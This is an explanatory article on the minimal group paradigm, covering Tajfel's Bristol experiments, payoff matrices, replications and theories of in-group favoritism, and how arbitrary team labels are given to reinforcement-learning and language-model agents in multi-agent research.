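# The minimal group paradigm and arbitrary team labels in AI training

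## What are a minimal group and an arbitrary team label?

Social psychologists use the minimal group paradigm to find out how little it takes for people to favor their own group. An experimenter sorts strangers into two groups on a trivial or random basis, removes the ordinary reasons for taking sides, and records how the members treat each other. Henri Tajfel described the method for general readers in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970. AI researchers have since adapted it by giving software agents a team color or name that has no bearing on the task, then checking whether the agents treat partners who share it differently from those who don't.

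Suppose a gym teacher hands out red and blue bibs from a shuffled pile to twenty children who have never met. For a child in red, the other reds are the in-group and the blues are the out-group. The bib is a marker, a visible sign of group membership. Before anyone plays, the teacher asks each child to divide ten stickers between two others, one in red and one in blue. A red child who gives seven to the red and three to the blue shows in-group favoritism, treating in-group members better than out-group members who are otherwise alike. If the red recipient were her cousin, or the blue one had just tripped her, the uneven split would be weak evidence that the bibs affected her choice.

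Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, call groups "minimal" only if they have no conflict of interest or earlier hostility, and their members do not interact and gain nothing for themselves by favoring their side. In their setup, each participant awards money to other people, knowing only each recipient's code number and group. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, adds that even minimal groups differ in how meaningless their labels are. A label with a plausible rationale, such as "overestimator", provides much more basis for a stereotype (perhaps overestimators are generous people) than a label assigned by coin toss.

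So a group can stop being minimal while its label stays arbitrary. Once the children have played a match in their bibs, they are no longer a minimal group, because they have a shared history and a set of opponents. An arbitrary team label is a looser notion. It is any marker that someone assigned without regard to anything about its bearer, whatever has happened since. Many artificial agents carry arbitrary labels but don't form minimal groups in the strict sense, because they have played with and against each other over a long training run.

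### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here a program that acts in a simulated world, by trial and reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which is whatever part of the world it can detect, and takes an action. It then gets a reward, which is a number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

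r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) describe how such a network develops in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start out random, so the agent's first actions follow no useful pattern. As the agent plays, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations, and those that led to less become less likely. Nobody programs in an instruction such as "find the red players", but if moving toward a certain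 patch of pixels tends to come before a reward, the network will learn to produce that movement when the patch appears.

The policy may depend on more than the latest observation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a suite of test games for groups of agents, defines a policy over the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Without some memory of this history, an agent can respond to what a partner did earlier only if the current observation still shows it.

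Other agents usually learn at the same time, so each agent's environment keeps changing as the others improve. What agents learn to do to each other depends on their rewards. Du and colleagues call a setting cooperative when all agents share one reward, competitive when one agent's gain is another's loss, and mixed-motive when agents have separate rewards that partly align and partly conflict. A match between two teams combines the first two, because players share a reward with their teammates and lose what the other team wins.

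### How a marker reaches the agent

A program receives a team label as numbers, which designers can supply in several ways. The method most like a real team shirt is to color a player's sprite, the small picture that represents the player on the screen. The agents in Köster and colleagues' study receive a color image of 88 by 88 pixels, built from sprites of 8 by 8. Red players have the red, green and blue values 150, 0, 0, and blue players have 0, 0, 150. Nothing in the image identifies these values as team labels, and the network has to pick the players out of the scene before their color can influence its actions.

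Other designs sort the input by team before the agent receives it. *Google Research Football* (2019), a simulated soccer environment, offers four input grids, one each for the home team, the away team, the ball and the active player. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark that uses battles from a strategy game, gives each agent a list with the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type of the allied and enemy units within its sight. The place of these numbers in the list, rather than an explicit label, shows whether a unit is an ally or an enemy. The agent also receives the last actions of the allies in view, so for those units the input combines identity with recent behavior. Researchers still train agents on these features, for example in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025).

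The most direct method is to tell each agent who its teammate is. In *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018), a four-player game with bombs and walls, each agent's observation includes a "Teammate" entry, which holds its partner's identity number, and three "Enemies" entries. In games without teams, the teammate entry is −1.

Designers often train one network to control every agent, and identity numbers can also tell that network which agent it is controlling. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports that in the video game Pong, algorithms with a shared network and no such input struggled because they could not distinguish which paddle they controlled. A common solution is to add a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's slot. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent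 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its effect as adding an agent-specific shift to the first layer of the network. For image inputs, one option in *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is an extra image layer that is all black or all white, depending on the agent's type.

"Red" describes only the partner, while "teammate" describes the partner's relation to the agent. An agent that has its own network and has always been red can learn to approach red things without representing its own color. This habit looks like in-group loyalty, but the agent would still approach red things if someone repainted it blue.

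A language model is a neural network that continues text, and the text it receives is its prompt. A researcher can place the model in a group by writing the group into the prompt. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) does this in a point-sharing game by adding team names to a log of past moves, in lines such as "A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10". The players have anonymous handles, and Chen reshuffles the team names for every new set of players so that neither name acquires a meaning. Deleting the words in brackets hides the labels and leaves the rest of the log unchanged.

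A prompt label can also be a fact about the system. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the label is the name of each agent's model family, which is commonly available when developers combine models from several families.

A network with random weights has no associations with the sprite's red color, which it receives as three numbers. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people on the same team tend to help each other. Chen can make "Blue" and "Gold" interchangeable by reshuffling them, but that can't remove the model's associations with the word "team".

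### When the marker carries information

Before the match in the gym, children in red and blue bibs are equally likely to share, so knowing a child's color should not help anyone predict how that child will behave. Köster and colleagues build their game on this pattern. Two agents earn more from an encounter the more similar their collected resources are, and color has no part in the rules.

In many team games, by contrast, a player's team affects how the game works. In Melting Pot's version of Capture the Flag, the whole winning team shares the payoff and players cannot zap teammates, so a red player can tell from color which players can knock it out. In another Melting Pot game, half the players have blue avatars and half have orange ones, and an encounter has an effect only between players of different colors. An agent that treats blue and orange players differently in that game has learned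 its rules. This is not favoritism, because the two groups differ in more than color.

Color can also show others what a player has recently done. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing game from the same suite, a player's avatar takes on the color of the berries it last planted, and may turn white when it eats one. Unlike a team shirt, this color changes with the player's behavior.

Color can become informative even if the designer keeps it out of the rules. If red agents begin to cooperate a little more with other reds, a red agent can then use a partner's color to predict how that partner will treat it, although the rules have not changed. Determining whether a marker carries information therefore requires measuring how the population of agents behaves, not just reading the rules.

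### Cooperation keyed to the marker or to behavior

Let P(cooperate | m, b) be the probability that an agent cooperates with a partner who has marker m and has behaved in way b. Cooperation is at least partly keyed to the marker if changing m alone changes this probability, and at least partly keyed to behavior if changing b alone changes it.

Suppose two agents are learning a simple ball game. Before each decision, an agent watches its partner either pass the ball to a third player or hog it, and then chooses whether to pass to that partner. In training, every partner in a red shirt passes the ball and every partner in a blue shirt hogs it. One agent learns the rule "pass to red shirts", and the other learns "pass to players who pass". Only the first two rows of the table occur in training.

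| Partner's shirt | Partner's move | Agent with the shirt rule | Agent with the conduct rule | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Blue | Hogs | Does not pass | Does not pass | Yes |
| Blue | Passes | Does not pass | Passes | No |
| Red | Hogs | Passes | Does not pass | No |

The two agents take the same action in every training situation and earn the same reward, so nobody could tell them apart from their scores or from a recording of their games. Then a reliable red teammate changes into a blue shirt and goes on passing exactly as before. The agent with the shirt rule stops passing to it, and the agent with the conduct rule carries on. (Why training may leave both rules open is a question for a later section.)

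Cooperation that depends on the marker is a broader idea than in-group favoritism. If red and blue agents both pass more readily to red agents, the behavior of both groups depends on the marker, but only the red agents are favoring their own group. A response to the marker also doesn't have to be a prejudice. A Pommerman agent that relies on its "Teammate" entry is using the input as the designers intended. If someone entered the wrong number, the agent might well help an opponent, but it would be sensible to attribute this to false information.

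Some games are at the other extreme, with no marker, so an agent can judge other players only by their conduct. *Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with a card game in which players do not know at first who is on their side. The agent keeps a confidence level for each other player, raising it when that player cooperates and lowering it when that player plays against the agent. Du and colleagues describe a related approach in which the agent uses an unfamiliar teammate's past actions to classify it as one of several known types, then picks a policy to suit that type.

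Real agents can fall anywhere between the two rules. An agent might pass to a generous partner 90% of the time when the partner wears red and 60% of the time when the partner wears blue, but pass only 20% of the time to a partner in red who hogs the ball. The shirt then makes a difference of 30 points and conduct a difference of 70. The balance may also shift during a game. An agent that hasn't yet seen its partner play might rely on the shirt at first, then ignore it after two or three passes. This agent would seem to respond to the shirt when tested with strangers and to conduct when tested with familiar partners, so the result of any test depends on how much of the partner's record the agent had received before it chose.

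## How strongly do people favor an arbitrary group?

Otten recounts that Tajfel and his colleagues planned to start with the simplest groups they could make and add one feature at a time until people began to discriminate. They didn't need to add any, because schoolboys favored their own group even when it was only a label. How much they favored it depended on the options the experimenter offered.

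An earlier experiment at first found no bias from a label alone. Rabbie and Horwitz (1969), as described in Brown's *Prejudice* (2011), divided Dutch schoolchildren who did not know each other into groups of four. They called the groups green and blue, supposedly for administrative reasons, and had the children work alone for a few minutes. Some children then learned that a coin toss would give one group new transistor radios and the other nothing. Control children heard nothing about radios. When all the children rated each other, those whose group had won or lost the toss rated their own group more favorably, but the control children showed no such bias. Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label alone was not enough to produce it. They later enlarged the control group and did find a statistically significant bias there, so the original control group was probably too small to reveal a weak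 effect.

### The Bristol schoolboys

Tajfel's first experiment involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a school in Bristol. They came to the laboratory in groups of eight and, according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, already knew each other. An experimenter flashed clusters of dots onto a screen, and each boy estimated how many there were. The experimenters then privately told each boy that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator" or, in another version, that his guesses were accurate or inaccurate. They had assigned these labels at random.

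Each boy knew his own group but not who else was in it. Every page of his booklet showed two rows of numbers, one for each of two other boys, who were identified only by code number and group. He had to choose one column, which set the payment to both boys. Each point was worth a tenth of a penny. He could not award money to himself, and because the recipients were anonymous, he could not favor a friend.

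On some pages, each boy divided money between two members of his own group, and on others between two members of the other group. The most important pages had one recipient from each group. If a boy split the money evenly between two members of the same group but unevenly across groups, he had evidently understood the task and was responding to the labels.

In a second experiment, the boys looked at 12 paintings by two "foreign painters" and said which they preferred. The experimenters again ignored the answers and randomly assigned each boy to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group", named after Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* gives the number of boys as 48. Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament published the full results in 1971 in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*.

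### One payoff matrix, column by column

The second experiment used number grids, called payoff matrices, to try to separate three things a boy might want: the most money for the two recipients together (joint profit), the most money for the member of his own group (in-group profit), or the widest gap in his own group's favor (difference). Suppose a boy in the Kandinsky group must divide points between member 74 of the Klee group and member 44 of his own. The table lists his 13 options, which Brown reprints from the 1971 paper.

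| Column | Klee member gets | Kandinsky member gets | Total | Kandinsky lead | What the choice achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 19 | 44 | −6 | Greatest joint profit and greatest in-group profit |
| 2 | 23 | 18 | 41 | −5 | |
| 3 | 21 | 17 | 38 | −4 | |
| 4 | 19 | 16 | 35 | −3 | |
| 5 | 17 | 15 | 32 | −2 | |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | 29 | −1 | |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 | Equal shares |
| 8 | 11 | 12 | 23 | +1 | |
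| 9 | 9 | 11 | 20 | +2 | |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 17 | +3 | |
| 11 | 5 | 9 | 14 | +4 | |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 11 | +5 | |
| 13 | 1 | 7 | 8 | +6 | Greatest difference in the in-group's favor |

Column 1 is best for a Kandinsky boy who wants to take as much money as possible from the experimenters, or who only wants his own group member to be well paid, but it gives the Klee member more than the Kandinsky member. With each further column, the Kandinsky member loses one point and the Klee member loses two, so choosing a later column only improves the Kandinsky member's position relative to the Klee member. In column 13, the Kandinsky member is six points ahead but gets only 7 points, 12 fewer than in column 1.

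For a boy in the Klee group, the same page presents no such conflict. Column 1 gives his side its greatest profit, its greatest lead (25 to 19) and the greatest total. The experimenters therefore gave each boy every matrix at least twice, once with the recipients' groups reversed. A boy who cares only about total or in-group profit should choose column 1 both times, and one who cares only about equality should choose column 7 both times. A boy who cares most about his side's lead should switch from one end of the matrix to the other when the groups are reversed.

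### What the boys chose

A simpler matrix in Brown's book shows the bias most plainly. Its 14 columns run from 18 points for one recipient and 5 for the other to the reverse, and each column adds up to 23. No column splits the points equally, so the fairest choices are 12–11 and 11–12. More than 70% of the boys chose a column that favored their own group, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

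Most of the boys favored their own group, but typically by a moderate amount. The average choice was between 14–9 and 13–10 in the in-group's favor, which gave the in-group member about 57% to 61% of the points. The most biased choice would have given 78%, so the average boy went about a quarter to two-fifths of the way from an even split to the greatest possible favoritism.

The matrix in the table produced the result that made the experiments famous. The Kandinsky boys' average choice was between columns 7 and 8, which gave their group member 12 or 13 points when he could have had 19. Brown treats this as evidence that the boys would give up their own side's money to beat the other side.

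On its own, this average is weaker evidence than it looks. A boy who wanted only an equal split would choose column 7, giving up six points of in-group money without any wish to win. Only the fraction of a column beyond that, worth less than one point, puts the in-group ahead. The boys may also have chosen very differently from one another. Lumen Learning gives the example of a boy who awards 8 points to his own side and 3 to the other (column 12) although 13 each was available. A few such boys and a larger number who chose equality could produce the same mean as a whole class that leaned slightly toward its own side.

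The evidence for a competitive motive therefore has to come from more than this one page. Tajfel and colleagues reported that joint profit had no significant effect on how the boys in the second experiment divided the money, that in-group profit did, and that the difference between the groups had the clearest effect. Later accounts differ in how strongly they support this ranking. Tajfel and Turner wrote in 1979 that there was "a good deal of evidence" that difference mattered more than in-group profit. In 2016 Otten wrote only that it did so "in some instances".

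Critics had meanwhile objected that the original matrices did not measure the motives independently. On the Klee boy's page, for example, three motives lead him to the same column. Otten reports that other researchers responded by designing new matrices, which reproduced the initial findings.

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys divided the money fairly between them. But Tajfel and Turner cite several experiments in which people gave two in-group members a combined amount closer to the maximum than they gave two out-group members. People gave the out-group less even when giving it more would have cost their own group nothing.

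### Openly random groups

The boys in Bristol believed that they had something in common with the rest of their group, if only a tendency to miscount dots. People often like those who resemble them, so perceived similarity could have produced the bias on its own. Tajfel and his co-authors did not expect a purely random grouping to produce bias. According to Hong and Ratner (2021), in *Minimal but Not Meaningless*, they thought it as implausible as bias between people on opposite benches of a train compartment.

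In 1973, Billig and Tajfel told participants that chance had decided their group, and the participants still favored it. Tajfel and Turner report that these random groups led to more discrimination than similarity between individuals did when no groups were involved.

Hong and Ratner add that the bias in the random groups was much weaker than in the original experiments. The two accounts are compatible because a random group can have more influence than similarity without a group, but less than a group whose members think they are alike.

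Later comparisons disagree about how much a reason for the grouping increases bias. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, cite a 1987 experiment by Herringer and Garza in which groups supposedly formed by preference or trait discriminated more than random ones. They also cite Perreault and Bourhis (1999), who found more discrimination among people who had chosen their group than among people assigned to one by the experimenter. Pinter and Greenwald (2011), however, found about the same bias in how people divided resources after each of four procedures: classification by taste in paintings, openly random classification, merely imagining that one belonged to a group, and memorizing the names of a group's members. People seem to favor their group even without a reason for the grouping, though a reason may strengthen the effect.

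### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Pechar and Kranton reviewed 84 minimal group experiments from 64 articles, covering 1970 to 2015. They included only experiments in which people allocated money, points or goods, and left out strategic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player's choice depends on what the other player might do.

Pechar and Kranton calculated how consistently each change to the basic design increased discrimination across experiments. An experiment scored 1 if discrimination rose by a statistically significant amount, 0.5 if the evidence was mixed and 0 if there was no increase. The average of these scores measures how consistent the results were, not how strong the bias was. A change that reliably adds half a point to the in-group's share could score 1, while a change with a large effect could score much lower if most of the experiments were too small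 to detect it.

The most consistent factor was how prominent the group was in people's minds and how strongly they identified with it, with a score of 0.80 across 15 experiments. Experimenters raised it, for example, by letting people choose their group or linking members' payments so that they shared a common fate. Making the out-group seem more similar to the in-group had the opposite effect.

Experiments that primed a social norm, by getting participants to think about it beforehand, scored 0.63. Reminders of loyalty or competition increased discrimination, and reminders of equality reduced it. Letting group members talk and develop their own norm did not increase discrimination in any of the three experiments that tried it, although most of the researchers had expected it to.

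The results for group status were contradictory (0.47 across 17 experiments). Several teams found more discrimination in low-status groups, but others found less discrimination or no difference. The legitimacy of the status may partly explain this, since people in high-status groups discriminated less when they had obviously gained their position by luck.

The amount of bias also depends on what people are handing out. In one experiment in the review, people discriminated more when handing out bonuses than when paying wages. In another, they discriminated more with time on a calculator that would help solve math problems than with money. Each comparison comes from a single experiment, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating any one percentage as the human level of bias.

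The number of groups can also affect in-group bias. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, compared three minimal groups with the usual two and found no significant bias when there were three. Pechar and Kranton list a second experiment, by Spielman in 2000, with the same result. If this result holds up, the bias in the classic two-group design is partly a response to having exactly one rival group.

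This slight preference persists when people can keep some of the money, although they put themselves first. Turner had participants divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous other person. According to Tajfel and Turner, people took relatively less for themselves when the other person belonged to their own minimal group than when that person belonged to the out-group. Harvey and Bourhis ran a version based on the board game Monopoly in which participants could also give money to themselves. Otten reports that participants gave themselves most of the money but still favored their own group with the remainder. Poor groups favored their own members whether chance or merit had determined who was rich, whereas rich groups did so strongly only if they had earned their wealth.

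### Replications, labels and countries

Brown counted more than 20 replications in several countries, though they might all have repeated the same artificial situation, in which participants had nothing but the group to respond to. Otten notes that some critics thought the design therefore drew unrealistic attention to group membership. Others suspected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports collected after the sessions, only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few did not always conform to it.

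Hong and Ratner reproduced the bias with modern methods, but also found that the labels themselves affected how people pictured the groups. In one experiment, participants joined a group of dot overestimators or underestimators, then sorted blurry faces into the two groups. Hong and Ratner used each participant's choices to construct an average picture of how that person imagined each group, and asked other people to rate the pictures on 13 traits. Participants had pictured their own group more favorably. But the ratings differed more between overestimators and underestimators than between in-group and out-group, even though the experimenters had said that estimating dots was unrelated to personality. When the labels were Klee and Kandinsky, group membership had a larger effect than the label.

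They then tested how participants divided resources. Participants favored their own group with both pairs of labels. With overestimators and underestimators, however, the label itself also affected the division, regardless of which group the participant belonged to. An experimenter who put everyone in the overestimator group could easily mistake a stereotype about overestimators for in-group favoritism. Researchers can avoid this by giving each label to half of the participants, much as Chen reshuffles the team names that language models see. Hong and Ratner complain that many researchers do not report whether they took this precaution.

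Most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of people. In Pechar and Kranton's review, 59 of the 64 articles had lead authors who worked in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, and the participants were mostly students. The size of the effect has varied in studies that compared countries. Falk and colleagues found in 2014 that Americans favored their minimal in-group more than Japanese participants did, and that differences in self-esteem accounted for part of the gap.

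The broadest comparison is a 2025 study of 20 countries by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup. According to *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, the study found in-group favoritism in every country, but its strength varied. A country's individualism and the uncertainty of life there, reflected for example in how effective its government was, helped predict that strength, sometimes in the opposite direction from what earlier theories implied. The tendency therefore looks widespread, but the exact figures from Bristol come from teenage boys at one English school.

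### Telling children that the groups mean nothing

Children show the bias too, from about age three in some experiments. Xin Yang and Yarrow Dunham tested whether it depends on believing the groups are meaningful. In their experiment, described in Scientific American's *In-Group Favoritism Is Difficult to Change*, children aged 5 to 8 placed a hand on a machine that sorted them into a green or an orange group. The researchers told half of the children that the machine could look deep inside them and find out which group they really belonged to, and told the other half that it sorted them at random, like flipping a coin.

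The explanation changed what the children believed about their groups but not how much they favored their own. Those with the "deep" machine were more likely to say, for instance, that members of their group would share a hobby and that they would have more friends in it when they grew up. But children in both conditions preferred their own group, thought its members more similar to themselves and shared more with them to the same degree.

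The children with the random machine may not have understood what "random" meant, so in a second experiment Yang and Dunham demonstrated with a real coin and explained that being put in a group by heads or tails "wouldn't really tell you very much about what people are like". Then, after the machine had assigned a child to one color, the experimenter made the group seem even less important by saying that the materials in that color had run out and moving the child to the other group.

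This time the children with the arbitrary groups showed less bias than the others in how much they liked their own group's members and how similar to themselves they thought those members were. For the third measure, sharing, the children divided one, three or five stickers between a green box and an orange box, without keeping any. The two conditions did not differ significantly in how likely children were to give more to their own group.

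The sticker task may partly explain why the bias persisted there. All three numbers of stickers were odd and none could be left over, so a child could not divide them equally. With a single sticker, even a very slight preference for green would decide which group got it. The task therefore shows which group a child prefers but is a poor measure of how strongly, so the preference could have weakened substantially without anyone noticing. Still, a thorough explanation failed to make the children share evenhandedly, even though it changed how they thought about the groups.

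In another experiment, which Otten attributes to MacDonald and colleagues, preschool children joined a minimal group and watched a video in which one person named familiar objects, such as a shoe, correctly and another named them incorrectly. The children then had to decide which of the two to trust about the name of an unfamiliar object. Normally they trusted the person who had been right. But when that person belonged to the out-group and the unreliable one to the in-group, they no longer trusted the reliable person more. The group label seems to have roughly canceled out what they had learned from the speakers' conduct. If they had followed the pure shirt rule from the ball game described earlier, they would have preferred the in-group speaker.

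### Fairness, and help without harm

People in minimal groups usually compromise between equal shares and favoring their own group. Brown considers four strategies that a participant might use: equal shares, the greatest total, random choice and favoring one's own group. Only the first and last occur with any regularity. The Bristol boys' average choices were also a compromise, much closer to an even split than to the option that most favored their own group.

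Pechar and Kranton cite a 2016 study by Kranton, Pease and colleagues, which found that minimal groups do not consistently lead everyone to discriminate. A group average therefore describes any one participant poorly, and it may rise because more people discriminate or because the same people discriminate more.

The payoff matrices also show a preference more clearly than they separate help from harm. When every column adds up to 23, each extra point for the in-group means one less for the out-group, so someone who only wants to help one recipient makes the same choice as someone who wants to hurt the other.

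Experimenters have tried to separate favoring one's own group from harming the other by asking people to hand out something unpleasant. In Otten's summary, people reliably favor their minimal group when they distribute rewards or judge good qualities, but a label alone does not reliably affect how they assign punishments or bad qualities. This suggests that most people are more willing to give their own group extra than to make the other group suffer.

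The evidence for that asymmetry is less uniform than Otten's summary implies. Pechar and Kranton gave the 13 experiments on the type of outcome a score of only 0.42, the lowest of any category. Three of them supported the asymmetry, but others found none or found it only under particular conditions. Amiot and Bourhis found it in 2005 only after group members had met and agreed on how to behave, while in Smith and Postmes's 2009 study it disappeared once members had communicated. In a 1996 experiment by Otten, Mummendey and Blanz, members of minority or low-status groups discriminated just as much with punishments as with rewards.

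## Why do people favor a group that means nothing?

Psychologists have offered five main explanations for favoritism in minimal groups. People may treat their group's standing as part of their own, expect fellow members to look after each other, or have evolved to watch for alliances. They may also be applying ordinary habits of learning, or just doing what they think the experimenter wants. Any of these could lead a boy in the Kandinsky group to give a little more to another member, so the original results are consistent with all five. Experiments can help separate them by changing a detail that should matter under one explanation but not another.

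### The group as part of the self

In Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory, people's picture of themselves includes the groups they belong to. A fan feels better about herself when her team wins, even though she didn't play. Because people want to think well of themselves, they want their groups to compare well with others. In a minimal group experiment, they can achieve this only by handing out points unevenly. This would explain why someone might accept a smaller payment for his own group to put it ahead of the other.

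Turner and colleagues' self-categorization theory, from 1987, addresses an earlier step, how someone comes to act as a group member at all. People can think of themselves as individuals or as examples of a category, depending partly on the situation. When a booklet identifies everyone by only a code number and a group, people have little other basis for categorizing themselves. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, treats the two theories as parts of a single social identity approach.

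The approach fits the finding that people discriminate more when the group is more prominent in their minds, but so do most competing explanations. Its more distinctive prediction is that if people discriminate to feel good about themselves, those with low self-esteem should discriminate more, and discriminating should raise self-esteem. Rivera, Vu and Backstrom (2024) recount earlier tests of this prediction in *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations*. In 1998, Rubin and Hewstone found more studies in which favoritism raised self-esteem than studies in which low self-esteem led to favoritism. Two years later, Aberson and colleagues pooled 34 studies and found that people with high self-esteem showed more favoritism, the opposite of what the theory seemed to require.

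Those reviews relied on measures that compare the two groups, so they could not distinguish liking one's own group from disliking the other. Rivera and colleagues combined 29 papers that measured the two attitudes separately. People with higher self-esteem liked their in-group more, with an average correlation of about 0.15, and liked the out-group slightly more too (0.06). Both correlations are weak, and the larger one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much people liked their in-group. Across 20 results from minimal groups, self-esteem had no relationship with how people rated the out-group.

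This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it. Rivera and colleagues had to exclude studies in which people divided a single set of points between the groups, the task that made minimal groups famous, in order to keep the two attitudes separate. None of the studies they included manipulated self-esteem, and a person's usual level of self-esteem may be a poor guide to whether she gets a brief lift from seeing her group ahead. Rubin and Hewstone suspected that researchers had too rarely measured the esteem people draw from a particular group. Rivera and colleagues did look at group-based self-esteem, but it predicted ratings of the out-group no better than personal self-esteem did.

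Another, simpler explanation is that most people think well of themselves and, when they join a group they know nothing about, may assume its members resemble them. Otten cites work by van Veelen and colleagues in which people who knew nothing else about their new group identified with it more if they projected their own traits onto it. This projection would make the in-group look good without any comparison with the out-group. It would also help explain why people are often more willing to reward their own side than to punish the other.

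### Expecting help from one's own side

The boys in Tajfel's experiment may have favored their own group because they expected its members to favor them in return. No boy could award money to himself, so what he took home depended on the other boys' choices.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues developed this idea into a theory called bounded generalized reciprocity. Reciprocity is "generalized" when Ann helps Bob and someone other than Bob later helps Ann. It is "bounded" when people expect it only within their group. In everyday groups, people earn a good reputation by helping other members and may be left out if they don't. According to the theory, people are so used to this that they behave the same way in a laboratory, even when nobody can repay them and the group will end in an hour.

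In 1993, Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka tested the theory by telling some participants that they would receive a fixed sum whatever the others chose. These participants could still put their own group ahead when dividing money between members of the two groups, so under social identity theory, they had the same reason to discriminate as the other participants. But they did not favor their group.

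The 1993 result seems to apply only to strictly minimal groups, whose members have not interacted with each other. Makimura and Yamagishi's *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment* repeated the experiment with groups whose members had interacted, and even people who did not depend on the others showed favoritism. The researchers concluded that their results fitted neither theory. Perhaps people who have already interacted feel a loyalty or obligation that a fixed payment doesn't remove.

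Another test varies whether the participant's partner knows her group. In the common-knowledge condition, they each know which group the other belongs to. In the one-sided condition, she knows his group but he doesn't know hers. Her sense of belonging should be the same in both. But if he can't tell that she is a fellow member, he has no reason to expect special treatment from her, and she can't get a reputation for letting the group down.

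Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, tested this with a dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result. The recipient cannot return a favor, so favoritism cannot be a bid for repayment from that person. The results supported their "group heuristic" model, which predicts favoritism when the two people's shared group membership is common knowledge, but not when only one of them knows about it.

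Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear*, found the same pattern in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The 92 non-student participants favored their minimal group only when both players knew each other's group. In that condition, participants who were more afraid of negative evaluation also showed more favoritism, as one would expect if they were protecting their reputation.

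These experiments are the best evidence that a label alone isn't always enough to produce favoritism. The participant and her partner have the same labels in both conditions, but her behavior changes with what he knows. A defender of social identity theory could reply that telling two people that they share a group also makes the group more prominent to them. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how strongly participants identified with the group in each condition.

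The reciprocity theory has less support outside the laboratory. In *The theoretical validity of Social Identity Theory*, a study of fans of a Japanese baseball team, Nakagawa, Yokota and Nakanishi (2015) noted that most earlier research on real groups had supported social identity theory. Even for minimal groups, part of the mechanism is uncertain. The reciprocity theory implies that people cooperate with in-group members because they expect those members to cooperate with them, but Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the role of this expectation "remains elusive" (*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*).

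### Groups that form without a marker

If people learn to expect help within groups, something must have produced groups in which members help each other. Many differences between groups, such as language or skin color, exist because people were already living apart, so those differences can't be what first divided them. In *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014) used a simulation to test whether groups could form among identical agents.

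Each pair of agents in the simulation has a closeness between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 for everyone. The program repeatedly picks a pair at random. The pair's closeness is the probability that they interact and, if they do, the probability that each of them cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. Two rules then change the closeness values:

- **Reciprocity.** If both agents cooperate, they move closer, and if both defect, they move apart. A parameter r sets the size of the step by dividing the remaining distance to 1 or to 0. With r = 3, one round of mutual cooperation raises closeness from 0.5 to about 0.83, and one round of mutual defection lowers it to about 0.17. If only one agent cooperates, nothing changes.
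- **Transitivity.** After cooperating, the two agents compare how close they are to every other agent. Whichever has the weaker opinion (the value nearer 0.5) moves toward the other's view, by an amount that depends on a parameter t. Suppose one agent's closeness to a third is 0.62 and its partner's is 0.10. With t = 2, the 0.62 falls to 0.31, so a mild friend becomes someone to avoid.

In every simulation with 50 agents and both rules, the population separated completely into distinct clusters. Agents cooperated within their cluster and defected against outsiders. Forming groups also raised agents' average payoff per interaction, which was 0 with neither rule, 0.24 with reciprocity alone and 0.47 with both. It would have been 1 if everyone had always cooperated.

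Runs with identical settings could end with one large group, several groups of similar size or mostly isolated agents, so complete separation did not always mean two rival camps. When Gray and colleagues made the agents more suspicious, so that they cooperated only with agents already quite close to them, groups could fail to form. Very trusting agents all joined a single group.

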